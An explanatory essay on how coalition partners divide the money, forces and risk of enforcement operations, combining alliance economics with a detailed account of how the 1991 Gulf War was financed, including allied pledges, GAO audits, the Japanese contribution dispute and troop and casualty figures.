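# Who Pays and Who Fights: Cost-Sharing in Multinational Enforcement Operations from the 1991 Gulf War to Libya 2011

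## What an enforcement operation costs and why states leave the bill to others

An enforcement operation is the use or threat of force by several states to make another state comply with a demand, for instance to leave a country it has invaded or to stop attacking its own population. The partners have to divide the money, forces and risk among themselves. This division, called burden-sharing, is seldom even. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and other governments, including some that sent no combat troops, covered most of the extra American spending. Over Libya in 2011, European and Arab air forces flew strikes but depended on American tanker and surveillance aircraft.

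The United Nations uses a narrower term, peace enforcement, which its *Terminology* defines as coercive measures, up to military force, explicitly authorised by the Security Council. "Enforcement operation" also covers campaigns that the Council never authorised, such as NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Authorisation matters for legality and may affect who joins, but someone has to pay for the operation whether or not the Council authorised it.

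### Money, forces and risk

A state that joins an enforcement operation spends money on fuel, ammunition, transport and pay. It also commits soldiers, ships and aircraft that it then cannot use elsewhere, and its government risks casualties, retaliation by the target, and blame if the operation goes badly. *International Burden Sharing in Alliances & Coalitions* (Candreva and Kaczorowski, 2025) adds help for refugees, damaged relations with third countries, and the loss of sovereignty when a state lets foreign warplanes cross its airspace.

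Their paper is a classroom exercise that shows how poorly these burdens match across countries. Five invented countries must share a $4 billion operation to push an invader out of one of them. Nation A, a superpower, has almost 85 per cent of the group's combined GDP. Nation D has about 3 per cent, so a split by GDP would charge it some $119 million. But Nation D also owns nearly half of the group's tanks and more than half of its artillery, so a planner who divided the burden by military capacity could ask it for much more. It also borders the invaded country, and its government fears both annoying the invader and seeing the war spill over. The exercise leaves students to decide whether Nation D should contribute less because it is exposed or more because it has more at stake. This is reasonable, since there is no common unit for measuring military equipment, money and fear.

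Real coalitions show the same mismatch. Deni (2023), in *We don't really know which NATO allies are pulling their weight*, compared Greece and Denmark in NATO's war in Afghanistan. Greece routinely spent more on defence than NATO's then target of 2 per cent of GDP, and Denmark routinely spent less. Yet Denmark took the greater risk. Its troops fought in the south, which saw some of the heaviest combat, and suffered one of the highest casualty rates per head of any contributor. Greek troops served mainly at Kabul's airport and in medical facilities. Greece had 3.34 per cent of NATO's forces but supplied only 1.2 per cent of the allied troops in Afghanistan at the height of the war, while Denmark had 0.51 per cent of the forces and supplied 0.56 per cent of the troops.

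### Three ways to count the money

*Operation Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, measures financial cost in three ways. Total cost is everything an operation uses, including the standing forces that taxpayers would have funded anyway. Incremental cost is only the spending and losses that would not have occurred without the operation. The funding requirement is the part of the incremental cost for which a government must find new money.

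Take an invented operation with three items on its bill, in millions of dollars:

| Item | Total cost | Incremental cost | Funding requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' regular pay | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Danger pay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost aircraft that the air force does not replace | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Sum | 150 | 50 | 10 |

The total cost of an operation includes the regular pay that soldiers would have drawn at home. The incremental cost leaves out that pay but counts the loss of an aircraft, even if nobody buys a replacement. The funding requirement leaves out an unreplaced aircraft because nobody has to find money for it. If these three measures come to $150 million, $50 million and $10 million, an ally that sent no troops but contributed $10 million has paid a fifteenth, a fifth or all of the bill, and a politician can truthfully quote any of these shares. The measures also differed for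 the Gulf War, with a total cost that GAO put at possibly over $120 billion, an incremental cost of $61.1 billion and a funding requirement of $54.1 billion.

The boundaries between the columns are disputed. Pentagon officials regarded equipment they would not replace as a sunk cost, while the auditors thought allied money should reimburse the US Treasury for it. Army officials admitted that they often could not tell war-related from ordinary maintenance, and that this got harder over time. Incremental cost is probably the fairest basis for asking partners to pay, because it isolates the costs the operation added. But it favors states with small armed forces, since a country that has paid for aircraft carriers for decades gets no credit for having them ready. None of the three measures captures risk, since a soldier's death enters the accounts mainly as a survivor's pension.

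### Why partners hold back

The standard explanation comes from *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, by the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser (1966). They wanted to explain why the United States carried so much of NATO's burden without assuming that Americans were morally better than their allies. They treated an alliance as the producer of a public good. A good is public in their sense if nobody who shares the goal can feasibly be excluded from the benefit, if an extra beneficiary takes little or nothing away from the rest, or both. The result of an enforcement operation is often a public good. If a coalition reopens a strait, for example, the tankers of states that sent no warships can sail through it too.

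Their model has two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same cost of defence but value it differently. On its own, each buys defence until another unit would be worth no more to it than it costs. Once they are allies, each also benefits from what the other buys, so it has more defence than it would pay for and cuts back. Because Little Atlantis wanted less defence, Big Atlantis's forces alone are more than enough for it, and it stops buying altogether. Big Atlantis then provides the same amount as it would have without the alliance.

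The state that values the result most therefore pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit. The partners together also buy too little, because each weighs the cost of another unit against only its own benefit. In this theory, "large" describes how much a state values the outcome, whatever the size of its economy, so the more worried of two equally rich states pays more.

Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one exception to lopsided burden-sharing. In all-out war, a state may put everything it can into defence regardless of how much its allies provide, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. Few enforcement operations threaten the survival of the states that mount them, so the exception will rarely help a coalition leader seeking contributions.

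### A worked example

Suppose a large state and a small state both want a third state to give way. Their combined effort is Q, and each unit of effort costs 4. One more unit is worth 12 − Q to the large state and 6 − Q/2 to the small one.

The large state adds effort until 12 − Q falls to 4, at 8 units. Another unit would then be worth only 2 to the small state and still cost 4, so the small state provides nothing. The large state gets benefits of 64 (12 × 8 − 8²/2) at a cost of 32, for a net gain of 32. The small state cares half as much about the outcome, so its benefits are only 32, but it pays nothing and has the same net gain.

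The two states together gain from adding effort until their marginal benefits sum to the cost of a unit, which happens at 9.33 units (18 − 3Q/2 = 4). The economist Erik Lindahl proposed that each should pay according to what it gains. At 9.33 units, the last unit is worth 2.67 to the large state and 1.33 to the small one. If each pays that amount for every unit, together they cover the cost of 4 exactly. Van Dam's *Defence burden sharing in Europe* applies Lindahl's rule to NATO's European members, using closeness to Moscow as a proxy for benefit.

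| Arrangement | Large state nets | Small state nets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state provides 8 units alone | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Both pay their marginal benefit on all 9.33 units | 43.6 | 21.8 | 65.3 |
| Large state provides 8; they split only the extra 1.33 units, two to one | 32.9 | 32.4 | 65.3 |

Paying by benefit raises the total effort but leaves the small state 10.2 worse off, so it will not agree unless somebody presses or rewards it. The large state gains 11.6 and could compensate the small state in full, but it would then bear almost the whole bill. The extra effort is worth only 2.2 to the small state, so it can pay no more than that without ending up worse off than before. The large state would have to pay the rest of the 37.3 total, about 94 per cent or more.

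This is a general problem with the rule. *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash* (Buchholz, Cornes and Peters, 2004) showed that switching to payment by benefit helps every state by ending the shortfall, but can hurt a state whose share of the cost goes up. In the paper's two-country example, both gain only if each has between four-ninths and five-ninths of their joint income. With many countries the shortfall is worse to begin with, so everyone is more likely to gain from ending it. A coalition of one giant and a few small partners looks closer to the case where a state loses.

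The third row of the table shows a version of Olson and Zeckhauser's preferred remedy, sharing the cost of additional units in the same proportions as their benefits. NATO already did something like this for pipelines and supply depots, where each member paid an agreed percentage. In this example, the remedy leaves both states slightly better off and removes the shortfall, but it hardly changes who pays. With these numbers, the states' dispute is mostly about how to divide the bill, because they have 1.3 to gain from better cooperation and more than 10 to gain or lose from the division. Other numbers would give a bigger shortfall.

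All of this depends on the small state's confidence that the large one will act anyway. If the large state could convincingly refuse, the small state would have to buy 4 units for itself and would net only 4, so it would do better to pay its share and net 21.8. But such a threat is hard to believe, because the large state would hurt itself most by carrying it out. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this gave small allies the stronger bargaining position, and that a large power loses its best threat, the threat not to help, as soon as it signs a treaty. They were writing about standing alliances. In a coalition formed for a single operation, the large state probably loses that threat when the fighting starts, which suggests that a leader who wants contributions should settle them before then.

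Appeals to fairness do not change these incentives, and Olson and Zeckhauser expected American lectures on the subject to be divisive. A leader also has no simple way to determine what each partner owes. Under Lindahl's rule, each state would pay according to its stake, but as van Dam points out, the difficulty is finding out states' honest preferences. A government that pays on this basis has every reason to understate its stake.

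### When a state gains something of its own

Many small states send something, although the theory, taken literally, predicts that they send nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser partly explained this with the example of Portugal. When it raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, it was pursuing a national aim, but those troops could also strengthen NATO. Later economists developed this idea into the joint product model, so called because the same forces produce several kinds of benefit at once.

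*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch 2000) distinguishes three kinds of benefit from military forces. Nuclear deterrence protects every ally equally. Conventional troops also protect allies, but spreading an army along a longer border leaves each stretch with less protection. Other benefits go only to the state that provides the forces, as with British troops in the Falklands or Greek and Turkish troops in Cyprus, so no state can obtain them by waiting for an ally to act. Free-riding, which means enjoying a result while others bear its cost, weakens as the share of the total benefit that a state can keep for itself or withhold from others grows.

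The worked example changes if the small state also gains privately from its own effort, with that gain worth 3 per unit at first and falling by 1 with each unit it adds. The small state now provides 1 unit, where its shared benefit of 2 and its private benefit of 2 together equal the cost. The large state drops to 7, so the total stays the same, but the small state is no longer a pure free-rider.

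The theory of pure public goods also assumes that one ally's effort can replace another's, but often it cannot. A fighter cannot do the work of a refuelling tanker, so a state that owns the only tankers cannot leave the refuelling to others.

In a wartime coalition, the private gain might be combat experience, the gratitude of the leading power or a say in the settlement. Including such gains makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since an observer can nearly always find some private motive once a state has joined. The theory is therefore persuasive only if the observer names the motive beforehand. Researchers have often tried to test such ideas. *NATO Burden Sharing Research along Three Paradigms* (Bogers, Beeres and Bollen, 2022) reviewed 153 journal papers on NATO alone.

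### Ways of dividing a bill

Unless states agree otherwise, each pays for the forces it sends. NATO calls this "costs lie where they fall." The rule is simple, but it gives partners the strongest reason to hold back, because any state that volunteers to fight must also cover its own expenses.

Partners can instead give cash to the states that fight, which shifts some of the expense but none of the risk. They can also give support in kind, such as fuel, water or shipping. GAO counted in-kind support in the incremental cost of the Gulf War but not in the funding requirement, because the United States did not need new money for what its allies had supplied.

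Money can also flow from the leader to a reluctant partner. A side payment is cash, debt relief or another favour that a state receives for joining an operation or tolerating it. In the theory, it is a private benefit tailored to the recipient. GAO's total for the Gulf War includes the American cancellation of Egypt's $7 billion debt.

Finally, the coalition can make the target pay. This spares all the partners the expense, but they can collect only if they win or already control some of the target's money.

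## How the 1991 Gulf War was paid for

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Five days later President George H. W. Bush ordered American forces to the Persian Gulf, where they eventually numbered about 540,000. The Pentagon had no budget for this, so it first took money from less urgent programmes. On 24 August the defence secretary invoked the Feed and Forage Act, an 1861 law that lets the armed forces run up bills for food, fuel and other necessities before Congress has voted the money. According to Johnson's *Cost Estimates for Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (1991), a thesis by an American naval officer, the Pentagon estimated its added costs for August and September at $2.7 billion and needed $2.1 billion of new money to meet them. Congress provided that money from the US Treasury on 1 October. By then American officials had spent weeks asking other governments to pay the costs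 that would follow.

### The 1990 appeal

Secretary of State James Baker and Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady led separate fundraising missions, which became known as the "tin cup" trips. On 7 September 1990, Baker met the emir of Kuwait, whose country Iraq was occupying. The emir promised $5 billion during 1990 for the campaign of the United States and the Gulf states against Iraq (Institute for Palestine Studies, *Friday, September 7, 1990*, 1990).

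After Brady went to Tokyo, Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, telephoned Bush on 13 September with his government's answer. The National Security Council's *Telcon with Toshiki Kaifu, Prime Minister of Japan, September 13, 1990* (1990) records the call. Japan had already promised $1 billion for the multinational force. Kaifu now added another $1 billion, plus $2 billion for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which he had divided between short-term and medium-term aid as Brady suggested. Bush replied that this was along the lines Brady had discussed. He also told Kaifu that some in Congress were always trying to blame Japan or Germany, that he wanted no scapegoats, and that he would tell Americans how hard Japan was trying. Washington thus made its requests in private and offered public thanks in return. Kaifu asked for more time to decide when to pay, because of his budget, and Bush agreed.

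Saudi Arabia made an open-ended commitment to support the American forces on its soil, without naming a sum. Pentagon officials later valued this commitment at about $3.3 billion by adding the goods and services the Saudis had provided by the end of December to the American expenses the Saudis had agreed to repay. This estimate made up a third of the money that Washington was said to have raised in 1990.

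With that included, six governments pledged about $9.7 billion: Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, Germany and South Korea. This equalled 88% of the nearly $11.1 billion that the build-up cost the United States in 1990, according to White House figures from February 1991 reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Pledge 88% of U.S. Gulf Costs for 1990* (1991). The three Gulf monarchies pledged 62% of the cost, and Germany, Japan and South Korea pledged nearly 26%.

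### The 1991 appeal

These pledges covered only the months to December, and the cost for 1991 was highly uncertain. The Pentagon had estimated $15 billion in added costs for the fiscal year that began in October 1990, assuming 210,000 troops and no fighting, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $8 billion for the same force. Then Bush roughly doubled the force. In his 4 January testimony as head of GAO, *Cost and Financing of Operation Desert Shield*, Bowsher (1991) put the added cost of more than 400,000 troops at around $30 billion without a war. He cited others' estimates that fighting would add hundreds of millions of dollars a day.

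Around the time the air campaign began on 17 January, American officials asked the same six governments for more money. They promised another $44.8 billion for the first three months of 1991. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia promised $13.5 billion each, Japan $9 billion, Germany $5.5 billion and the Emirates about $3 billion.

How Washington arrived at these amounts is unclear. Press reports described a formula under which Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would together cover 60 per cent of the cost, Japan 20 per cent, and the United States and its other allies the remaining 20. Officials who had worked on the requests told Johnson that they had used no particular formula. Yet the pledges closely matched the reported one, with Saudi Arabia and Kuwait promising 60 per cent of the $44.8 billion and Japan 20 per cent. Perhaps the officials had a rough rule that they preferred not to call a formula, or a journalist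 may have derived the formula from the pledges.

Japan's share came out of a meeting in New York between Brady and his counterpart, Ryutaro Hashimoto. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US asked Japan to send SDF during Gulf War* (2021), former Japanese officials recalled thirty years later that the total the Americans sought had no basis, but that there was "no other choice" than to pay it.

This success is hard to explain with Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances. It implies that a leader already committed to fighting should find it hard to raise money, because its partners know it will fight without their help. But about 82 per cent of the pledged money came from the 1991 appeal. Kuwait's rulers wanted their country back and Saudi Arabia had the Iraqi army next door, so both had a huge stake in the result, although under the theory they could still have hoped that Washington would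 pay. Japan's case fits the theory better if its interests beyond the war are considered. Its officials seem to have feared that a refusal would damage relations with the United States, and no other contributor could bear that harm for them.

Paying was a burden for the oil states too. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, January 10, 1991* (1991) cites a New York Times calculation that the crisis had earned Saudi Arabia roughly $15 billion in extra oil profits between August and December. By then it had committed $30 billion in connection with the crisis, including money for countries other than the United States.

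### What each government promised and paid

GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), an audit, shows where the contributions stood in April 1992, by which time nearly all the money had arrived. The figures are in millions of dollars and cover only what went to the United States.

| Contributor | Pledged for 1990 | Pledged for 1991 | Total pledged | Cash received | In-kind support received | Total received |
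|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3,339 | 13,500 | 16,839 | 12,809 | 4,030 | 16,839 |
| Kuwait | 2,506 | 13,500 | 16,006 | 16,015 | 43 | 16,058 |
| Japan | 1,680 | 8,332 | 10,012 | 9,441 | 571 | 10,012 |
| Germany | 1,072 | 5,500 | 6,572 | 5,772 | 683 | 6,455 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,000 | 3,088 | 4,088 | 3,870 | 218 | 4,088 |
| South Korea | 80 | 275 | 355 | 150 | 101 | 251 |
| Others | 3 | 23 | 26 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
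| Total | 9,680 | 44,218 | 53,898 | 48,064 | 5,668 | 53,732 |

Almost nine-tenths of the support came as cash. The three Gulf monarchies gave 69 per cent of the total, and countries other than the six main contributors gave $29 million combined.

The two shortfalls in the table partly reflect offers of aid that the Pentagon did not need. Germany had set aside ammunition worth over $200 million, which the Pentagon declined because the war had ended. American officials counted the German pledge as fulfilled. Korea offered more ships, aircraft and equipment than the Pentagon could use, and the two governments were still discussing what to do about the remaining $104 million.

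Other coalition members also collected money. The British government's list of contributions in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows £518 million received in one financial year and £1,510 million received or expected in the next (*HC Deb 23 April 1991 vol 189 cc385-7W*, 1991). Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Germany and the United Arab Emirates contributed the most.

Payment lagged well behind the promises. By the end of 1990, the United States had received about $4.6 billion in cash and recorded gifts. The later totals were as follows:

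| Date | Received, in billions of dollars | Share of pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 1991 | 25.6 | 47% |
| 30 July 1991 | 46.1 | 85% |
| 15 November 1991 | 50.5 | 94% |
| 10 April 1992 | 53.7 | over 99% |

The March figure comes from a Senate committee's list reported in MEES's *US Details Allies' Contributions to Gulf War* (1991). The July figure comes from *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Conahan, 1991), testimony by a senior GAO official, and the November figure from GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991). On 20 February, days before the ground offensive, cash deposits stood at only $12.2 billion. About three-quarters of the cash therefore arrived when the fighting was almost over or had finished, and American troops could not make their fighting conditional on receiving it.

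Congress worried that governments would lose interest in contributing once Iraq had left Kuwait. In April 1991 it banned arms sales to countries that failed to meet their pledges. It also told the Pentagon to stop reimbursing such countries for local workers at American bases, although the defence secretary could waive this rule. It is hard to tell how much these threats achieved. At the end of July, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the two governments with the most at stake, had the largest arrears. Saudi Arabia owed $4.1 billion and had given no timetable for paying, and Kuwait owed $3.5 billion. Both later paid in full.

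### The Defense Cooperation Account

Washington also needed somewhere to put the money. Since 1954 an American law had allowed people to give money for national defence, which the Treasury could pass to the Pentagon without asking Congress. The Bush administration wanted a similar arrangement for allied contributions, with the defence secretary deciding how to use them. Congress refused. Johnson suggests this may have been because officials had mismanaged money outside Congress's control in the Iran-Contra affair a few years earlier, or because Congress feared the administration would use foreign cash to get round the spending limits they had just agreed.

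On 1 October 1990, in Public Law 101-403, Congress let the defence secretary accept money, property and services from any person, foreign government or international organisation. But the money had to go into a new Treasury account, the Defense Cooperation Account, and only a further act of Congress could release it. Congress also ordered GAO to audit the contributions every year.

Foreign governments paid by bank wire. Payments in dollars went straight into the account, while the Federal Reserve Bank of New York converted payments in the governments' own currencies before depositing them. In the fiscal year to September 1991, foreign governments made 49 payments in dollars and 11 in other currencies. Members of the public also sent cheques. At least 717 individuals had given a total of $687,000, some of it before the crisis.

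Within a day or two of receiving a payment from an ally, Pentagon officials had the Treasury invest it in short-term US government securities. In effect, the US government was borrowing the allies' money until Congress decided how to spend it. When officials needed cash for an authorised transfer, the Treasury sold some of the securities and returned the principal and interest to the account. By April 1992 the interest had reached $685 million.

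Congress released $1 billion from the allied account in November 1990. On 22 February 1991, in the last week of the war, Bush asked for $42.6 billion more. He also wanted the defence secretary to be free to move money out of the account with only the White House budget office's approval, and he asked for a separate $15 billion of American money as working capital in case allied payments came late. Congress voted the $42.6 billion in April but refused the discretion he wanted, which critics saw as a blank cheque. It put the $15 billion into a reserve, the Persian Gulf Regional Defense Fund. The Pentagon could draw on this only if the allied account ran short of what Congress had already approved, after seven days' notice, and on the understanding that later contributions would replace the money. The Pentagon never needed to draw on the reserve, but Congress took $320.5 million from it for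 relief work, mainly among Iraqi Kurds.

By June 1991, Congress had authorised $44.5 billion from the account, including two smaller releases. The Pentagon did not transfer all of it before the fiscal year ended, so permission to spend $8.4 billion lapsed. The money stayed in the account, and in December Congress renewed $6.3 billion of the lapsed permission and added $4.1 billion.

By the end of September 1991, $36.1 billion had left the account. Of this, $24.1 billion went to operations and maintenance, $5.8 billion to military pay and $5.3 billion to procurement. About $500 million went to other parts of the government, including the Departments of Veterans Affairs and State.

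Under this arrangement, contributors could trace their money into the Pentagon's budget but not to specific purchases. GAO found that every contribution had reached the account and every transfer had gone where Congress allowed, but it could not confirm that the armed forces had spent the money on the added costs of the war. Military accounting systems recorded a unit's total spending, and officials higher up had to estimate what it would have spent in peacetime. GAO had earlier described one command that reported $1.5 billion of war expenses in three months and put about $1 billion of it under "Special Activities," which its budget officials could not break down further.

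### Putting a price on gifts

In-kind support reduced the American bill without passing through the account. Officials still had to put a value on it, because several governments had pledged contributions worth a total amount and Congress wanted to know how much each had contributed.

Japan's gifts were the simplest to value because its government bought goods and services under contract and reported what the contracts had cost. It supplied cars, fuel trucks, computers, medical equipment, building work, televisions and stereos. Nearly three-quarters of the equipment, materials and services by value came from American suppliers. Germany sent trucks, generators and 60 vehicles for detecting chemical weapons. Some of its equipment had belonged to the army of East Germany, which had just ceased to exist, and German officials had no record of what it had cost. They estimated its value and deducted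 an amount for age and condition. Some of the East German heavy transporters arrived in poor condition, and the people trained to maintain them had moved to other jobs.

The Saudi contribution was much larger and much harder to value. Under an agreement of November 1990, Saudi Arabia provided food, fuel, water, transport and buildings, but American officers never saw what the Saudi government had paid. They estimated the value by asking local suppliers, looking up old American contracts or using standard American prices. For fuel they used $1.08 a gallon, the average price the Pentagon had paid for jet fuel in September 1990. For electricity, water and telephone calls at Saudi buildings, they had no bills and relied on their own judgement.

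GAO calculated that about $3.9 billion (70 per cent) of the $5.6 billion of in-kind support was valued using estimates alone. It did not say whether these were too high or too low. A large oil producer can probably supply fuel for less than a foreign army pays on the market during an oil shock, so the estimated value of the fuel may overstate what it cost Saudi Arabia, but it is a more reasonable measure of what the United States saved.

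The auditors also found clear mistakes, all of which the Pentagon corrected. Officials had overvalued German trucks and tractors by about $44 million. The US Army had credited Saudi Arabia with $9.5 million for refrigerator vans that the Americans had leased themselves, and the Marines had left out $432,000 of Saudi water and medical services. Together these mistakes came to about 1 per cent of the in-kind total, so they mattered far less than the guesswork in the Saudi figures.

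Free goods and services also caused a billing problem inside the Pentagon. The Military Airlift Command flew troops and cargo for the other services and charged them for it. During the war it received free fuel and some free flights from allies but went on billing at its normal rates. Those rates included a charge for fixed costs, spread over 450,000 planned flying hours, which the command kept collecting after it had recovered those costs in full. The services paid largely with money from the allied account, so one ally's cash could end up paying for fuel that another had donated.

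### The dispute over Japan's $9 billion

Conahan knew of no formal written agreement behind either the Japanese or the Korean pledge for 1991. American officials left the January talks believing that Japan would give $9 billion, all of it to the United States. In early February the Japanese government announced that the money was for the multinational forces and needed the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Diet approved it in March, but by then the yen had fallen and the contribution was worth only about $8.5 billion.

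The two governments therefore disagreed about two things: whether Japan had promised a sum in dollars or in yen, and whether other members of the coalition could have some of it. The currency question got much of the attention. In April the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the missing dollars had become a symbol in Congress of other grievances against Japan. But the amounts show that the question of who would receive the money was the bigger one:

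| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| What Washington expected | 9,000 |
| Fall in the yen | −468 |
| Japanese payments to other countries | −700 |
| Extra Japanese payment in July 1991 | +500 |
| What Washington received | 8,332 |

The written record mostly supports the Japanese version. In September 1990 Japan set up a Gulf Peace Fund with the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab monarchies. The exchange of notes published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (1990) fixed Japan's payment in yen, at ¥122.88 billion, and earmarked it for "countries" acting under UN resolutions. A committee of Japan's ambassador in Riyadh and the Council's secretary-general would decide the details. On 31 January 1991, a week after Japan announced the new $9 billion pledge, a British minister described it to Parliament as a contribution "for the multinational forces", according to Hansard's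 *HC Deb 31 January 1991 vol 184 c604W* (1991). At least one ally had therefore understood it this way almost from the start. Brady and Hashimoto may still have agreed on something different in New York.

Britain's experience also shows that the governments could have avoided the quarrel about the yen by specifying an exchange rate in advance, which would have settled who bore the loss. Japan had announced its commitments to Britain in dollars but stipulated at the time that it would pay at its own accounting rate of 130 yen to the dollar. Hansard's *HL Deb 18 June 1991 vol 530 c5WA* (1991) records that Britain received yen at this rate for pledges of $50 million and $300 million. If Japan applied the same rate to the $9 billion, it owed ¥1,170 billion, which would have been worth $8.53 billion once the yen had fallen to about 137 to the dollar.

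MEES's *New Japanese Commitment Takes Total Gulf War Donations to $9bn* (1991) reported that Japan promised another ¥70 billion, or about $500 million, in July 1991. The money was officially for costs after the fighting, but it also gave Bush and Kaifu a way to end their dispute over Japan's contribution. When they met at Bush's summer house in Maine on 11 July, Bush accepted the Japanese account of how it had divided the money. He called the matter "totally resolved" at their press conference (The American Presidency Project, *Joint News Conference of President Bush and Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu*). The White House budget office then lowered the recorded pledge from $9 billion to the $8.332 billion that Japan had paid.

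The table of pledges shows Japan paying in full partly because of this revision. Japan paid the United States about 93 per cent of the original $9 billion. Officials had also made a smaller adjustment to the 1990 pledge. Japan had kept $100 million in reserve, and the Americans had assumed they would get $80 million of it but got $20 million.

South Korea pledged less money, but its officials gave more contradictory accounts of who it was for. In January 1991 the government pledged $280 million for the multinational force and "the U.S. in particular." In February the defence minister wrote to his American counterpart that the money was for the United States alone. In June a deputy foreign minister wrote that it was for the whole force. Korea gave $30 million to Britain, and in July Washington accepted this and reduced the recorded pledge by the same amount.

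### The claim that Washington made a profit

Early in the crisis, on 8 September 1990, the New York Times wrote that the contributions might "even produce a profit for the Treasury", according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology. *US Stands to Make $800mn Profit from Gulf War Contributions* (1991), published that November in the oil-industry newsletter MEES, reported on a GAO study from September 1991.

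GAO arrived at the $800 million surplus by subtracting the $47.5 billion that the White House budget office estimated the government would need for fiscal years 1991 and 1992 from $48.3 billion in cash pledges. This left out the $2.1 billion that American taxpayers had supplied for August and September 1990. Including that amount alone turns the surplus into a $1.3 billion shortfall.

There were better reasons to suspect that the allies were overpaying. The Pentagon had ordered supplies for a 90-day war, but the fighting lasted about six weeks, and the services were cancelling orders. The largest item in the Marine Corps' munitions expenses was munitions in crates that troops had opened but not used up. GAO's *Cost of Operation Desert Shield and Desert Storm and Allied Contributions* (1991) estimated that only about $33 billion in new money was needed in fiscal year 1991. TIME's *The Gulf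 War Off the Hook* said that allied money should cover the whole bill if GAO was right.

Other costs went up later. Army officials had expected to spend $1.7 billion on repairing equipment, then found problems that early inspections had missed and raised the estimate to almost $3.5 billion. By May 1992 GAO had the fuller figures for the three kinds of cost, and they can be set against what the allies gave:

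| Measure | Cost, in billions of dollars | Allied contribution that matches it | Share covered | Left for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | possibly over 120 | 53.7 (cash and in-kind) | about 45% | over 66 |
| Incremental cost | 61.1 | 53.7 (cash and in-kind) | 88% | 7.4 |
| Funding requirement | 54.1 | 48.1 (cash only) | 89% | 6.0 |

Only the allies' cash contributions should be compared with the $54.1 billion funding requirement, because the requirement already excludes anything the United States received free. The $53.7 billion contribution total includes Saudi fuel and Japanese trucks, so using it would put the allied share too high, at 99 per cent.

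The 88 per cent figure is the best short answer to how much of the war's added cost other governments paid. It is unrelated to the White House's figure for 1990, which is also 88 per cent. The American Legion (2011), a veterans' organisation, was still using the war-cost figure twenty years later to argue that the funding strategy had worked.

The 45 per cent figure is less firm. About $50 billion of the total is GAO's estimate of what it cost to raise, equip and maintain the forces that went to the Gulf, and another $10 billion covers related items such as Egypt's cancelled debt. Many people would say that the United States would have paid for those forces anyway. Bowsher defended counting them on the grounds that Congress might have cut the defence budget further without the crisis, and that the United States had long measured its contribution to NATO in the same way. His first argument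 is plausible, since the Cold War was ending, but it justifies counting only the forces that Congress would have cut, and nobody knows how many those were.

The profit claim is partly true. The Pentagon's internal suppliers had overcharged and the services had bought more than they used, so war money left surpluses of at least $2.6 billion in the suppliers' funds. Congress used $600 million of this to reduce the ordinary defence budget for 1992, and the Pentagon lowered its 1993 request by about $2 billion because of the surpluses. Allied governments therefore helped pay for some of America's peacetime defence. But even if the whole $2.6 billion is subtracted from the $7.4 billion gap in incremental costs, the United States still paid almost $5 billion.

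The money left in the account looks like a profit too. The allies had paid in $48.1 billion, which had earned $0.7 billion in interest, and Congress had made $46.5 billion available to spend. That left almost $2.3 billion. At the same time, the government had never charged the account for at least $4.3 billion of incremental costs:

- $2.1 billion that Congress had voted from the Treasury before any allied cash was available
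- $1 billion that the Pentagon had moved from other programmes
- $1.2 billion of lost equipment and used munitions that it did not intend to replace

GAO wanted Congress to use the $2.3 billion in the account to repay the Treasury for its losses before anything else. The Pentagon preferred to keep the money for future repairs. The balance would have covered only about half of the Treasury's losses, and it remained only because the bill had not yet been settled.

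Future benefits for veterans make the final sum uncertain. The Pentagon estimated their present value, the amount it would have to set aside at once to cover future payments, at $3.9 billion. Pensions for veterans and their survivors accounted for $2.5 billion of this, over 100 years. Other veterans' benefits came to $800 million, and extra retirement credits for reservists to $400 million over 50 years. Nearly $300 million more had already been funded. Small changes in the assumed interest rate, inflation or number of eligible people would change these estimates a great deal.

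Congress had said that the allied account should pay for the benefits, but it had also counted only those paid in fiscal years 1991 to 1995 as incremental costs of the war. Most of the $3.9 billion in benefits falls after that period. Excluding all of it lowers the incremental cost to $57.2 billion and raises the allied share to 94 per cent. The funding requirement drops to $50.2 billion, still about $2 billion more than the allies sent in cash.

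## Who fought and who only paid in 1991

Of the six governments that covered most of the American bill, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates also sent troops to fight. Japan and Germany paid large sums but kept their soldiers out of the war. South Korea gave much less money and sent about 200 personnel. Britain, France, Egypt and Syria each sent thousands of troops but paid nothing towards American costs. According to Conahan, a total of 36 countries sent ground, air or naval forces or support units to the region.

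### Troops and deaths

The troop figures below come from the Institute of Medicine's *Gulf War Veterans* (2001). The figures for American deaths come from the Pentagon's GulfLINK website, the British total from the Royal British Legion, and the remaining death counts from a compilation called *Online Memorials*.

| Country | Troops at peak | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 541,400 | 292 (147 in battle) |
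| Saudi Arabia | 100,000 | 18 |
| United Kingdom | 45,400 | 47 |
| Egypt | 33,600 | 2 |
| France | 14,600 | 2 |
| Syria | 14,500 | 2 |
| Kuwait | 9,900 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4,300 | 6 |
| Senegal | 500 | 92 (in a plane crash) |

The United States supplied about two-thirds of the coalition's troops and suffered about two-thirds of its combat deaths. In April 1991, a British minister told Parliament that 142 Americans, 25 Britons, one Kuwaiti and 51 others had been killed in action (Hansard 1991). British troops were about twice as likely as Americans to die in combat. Nearly a fifth of Senegal's contingent died, none of them in combat.

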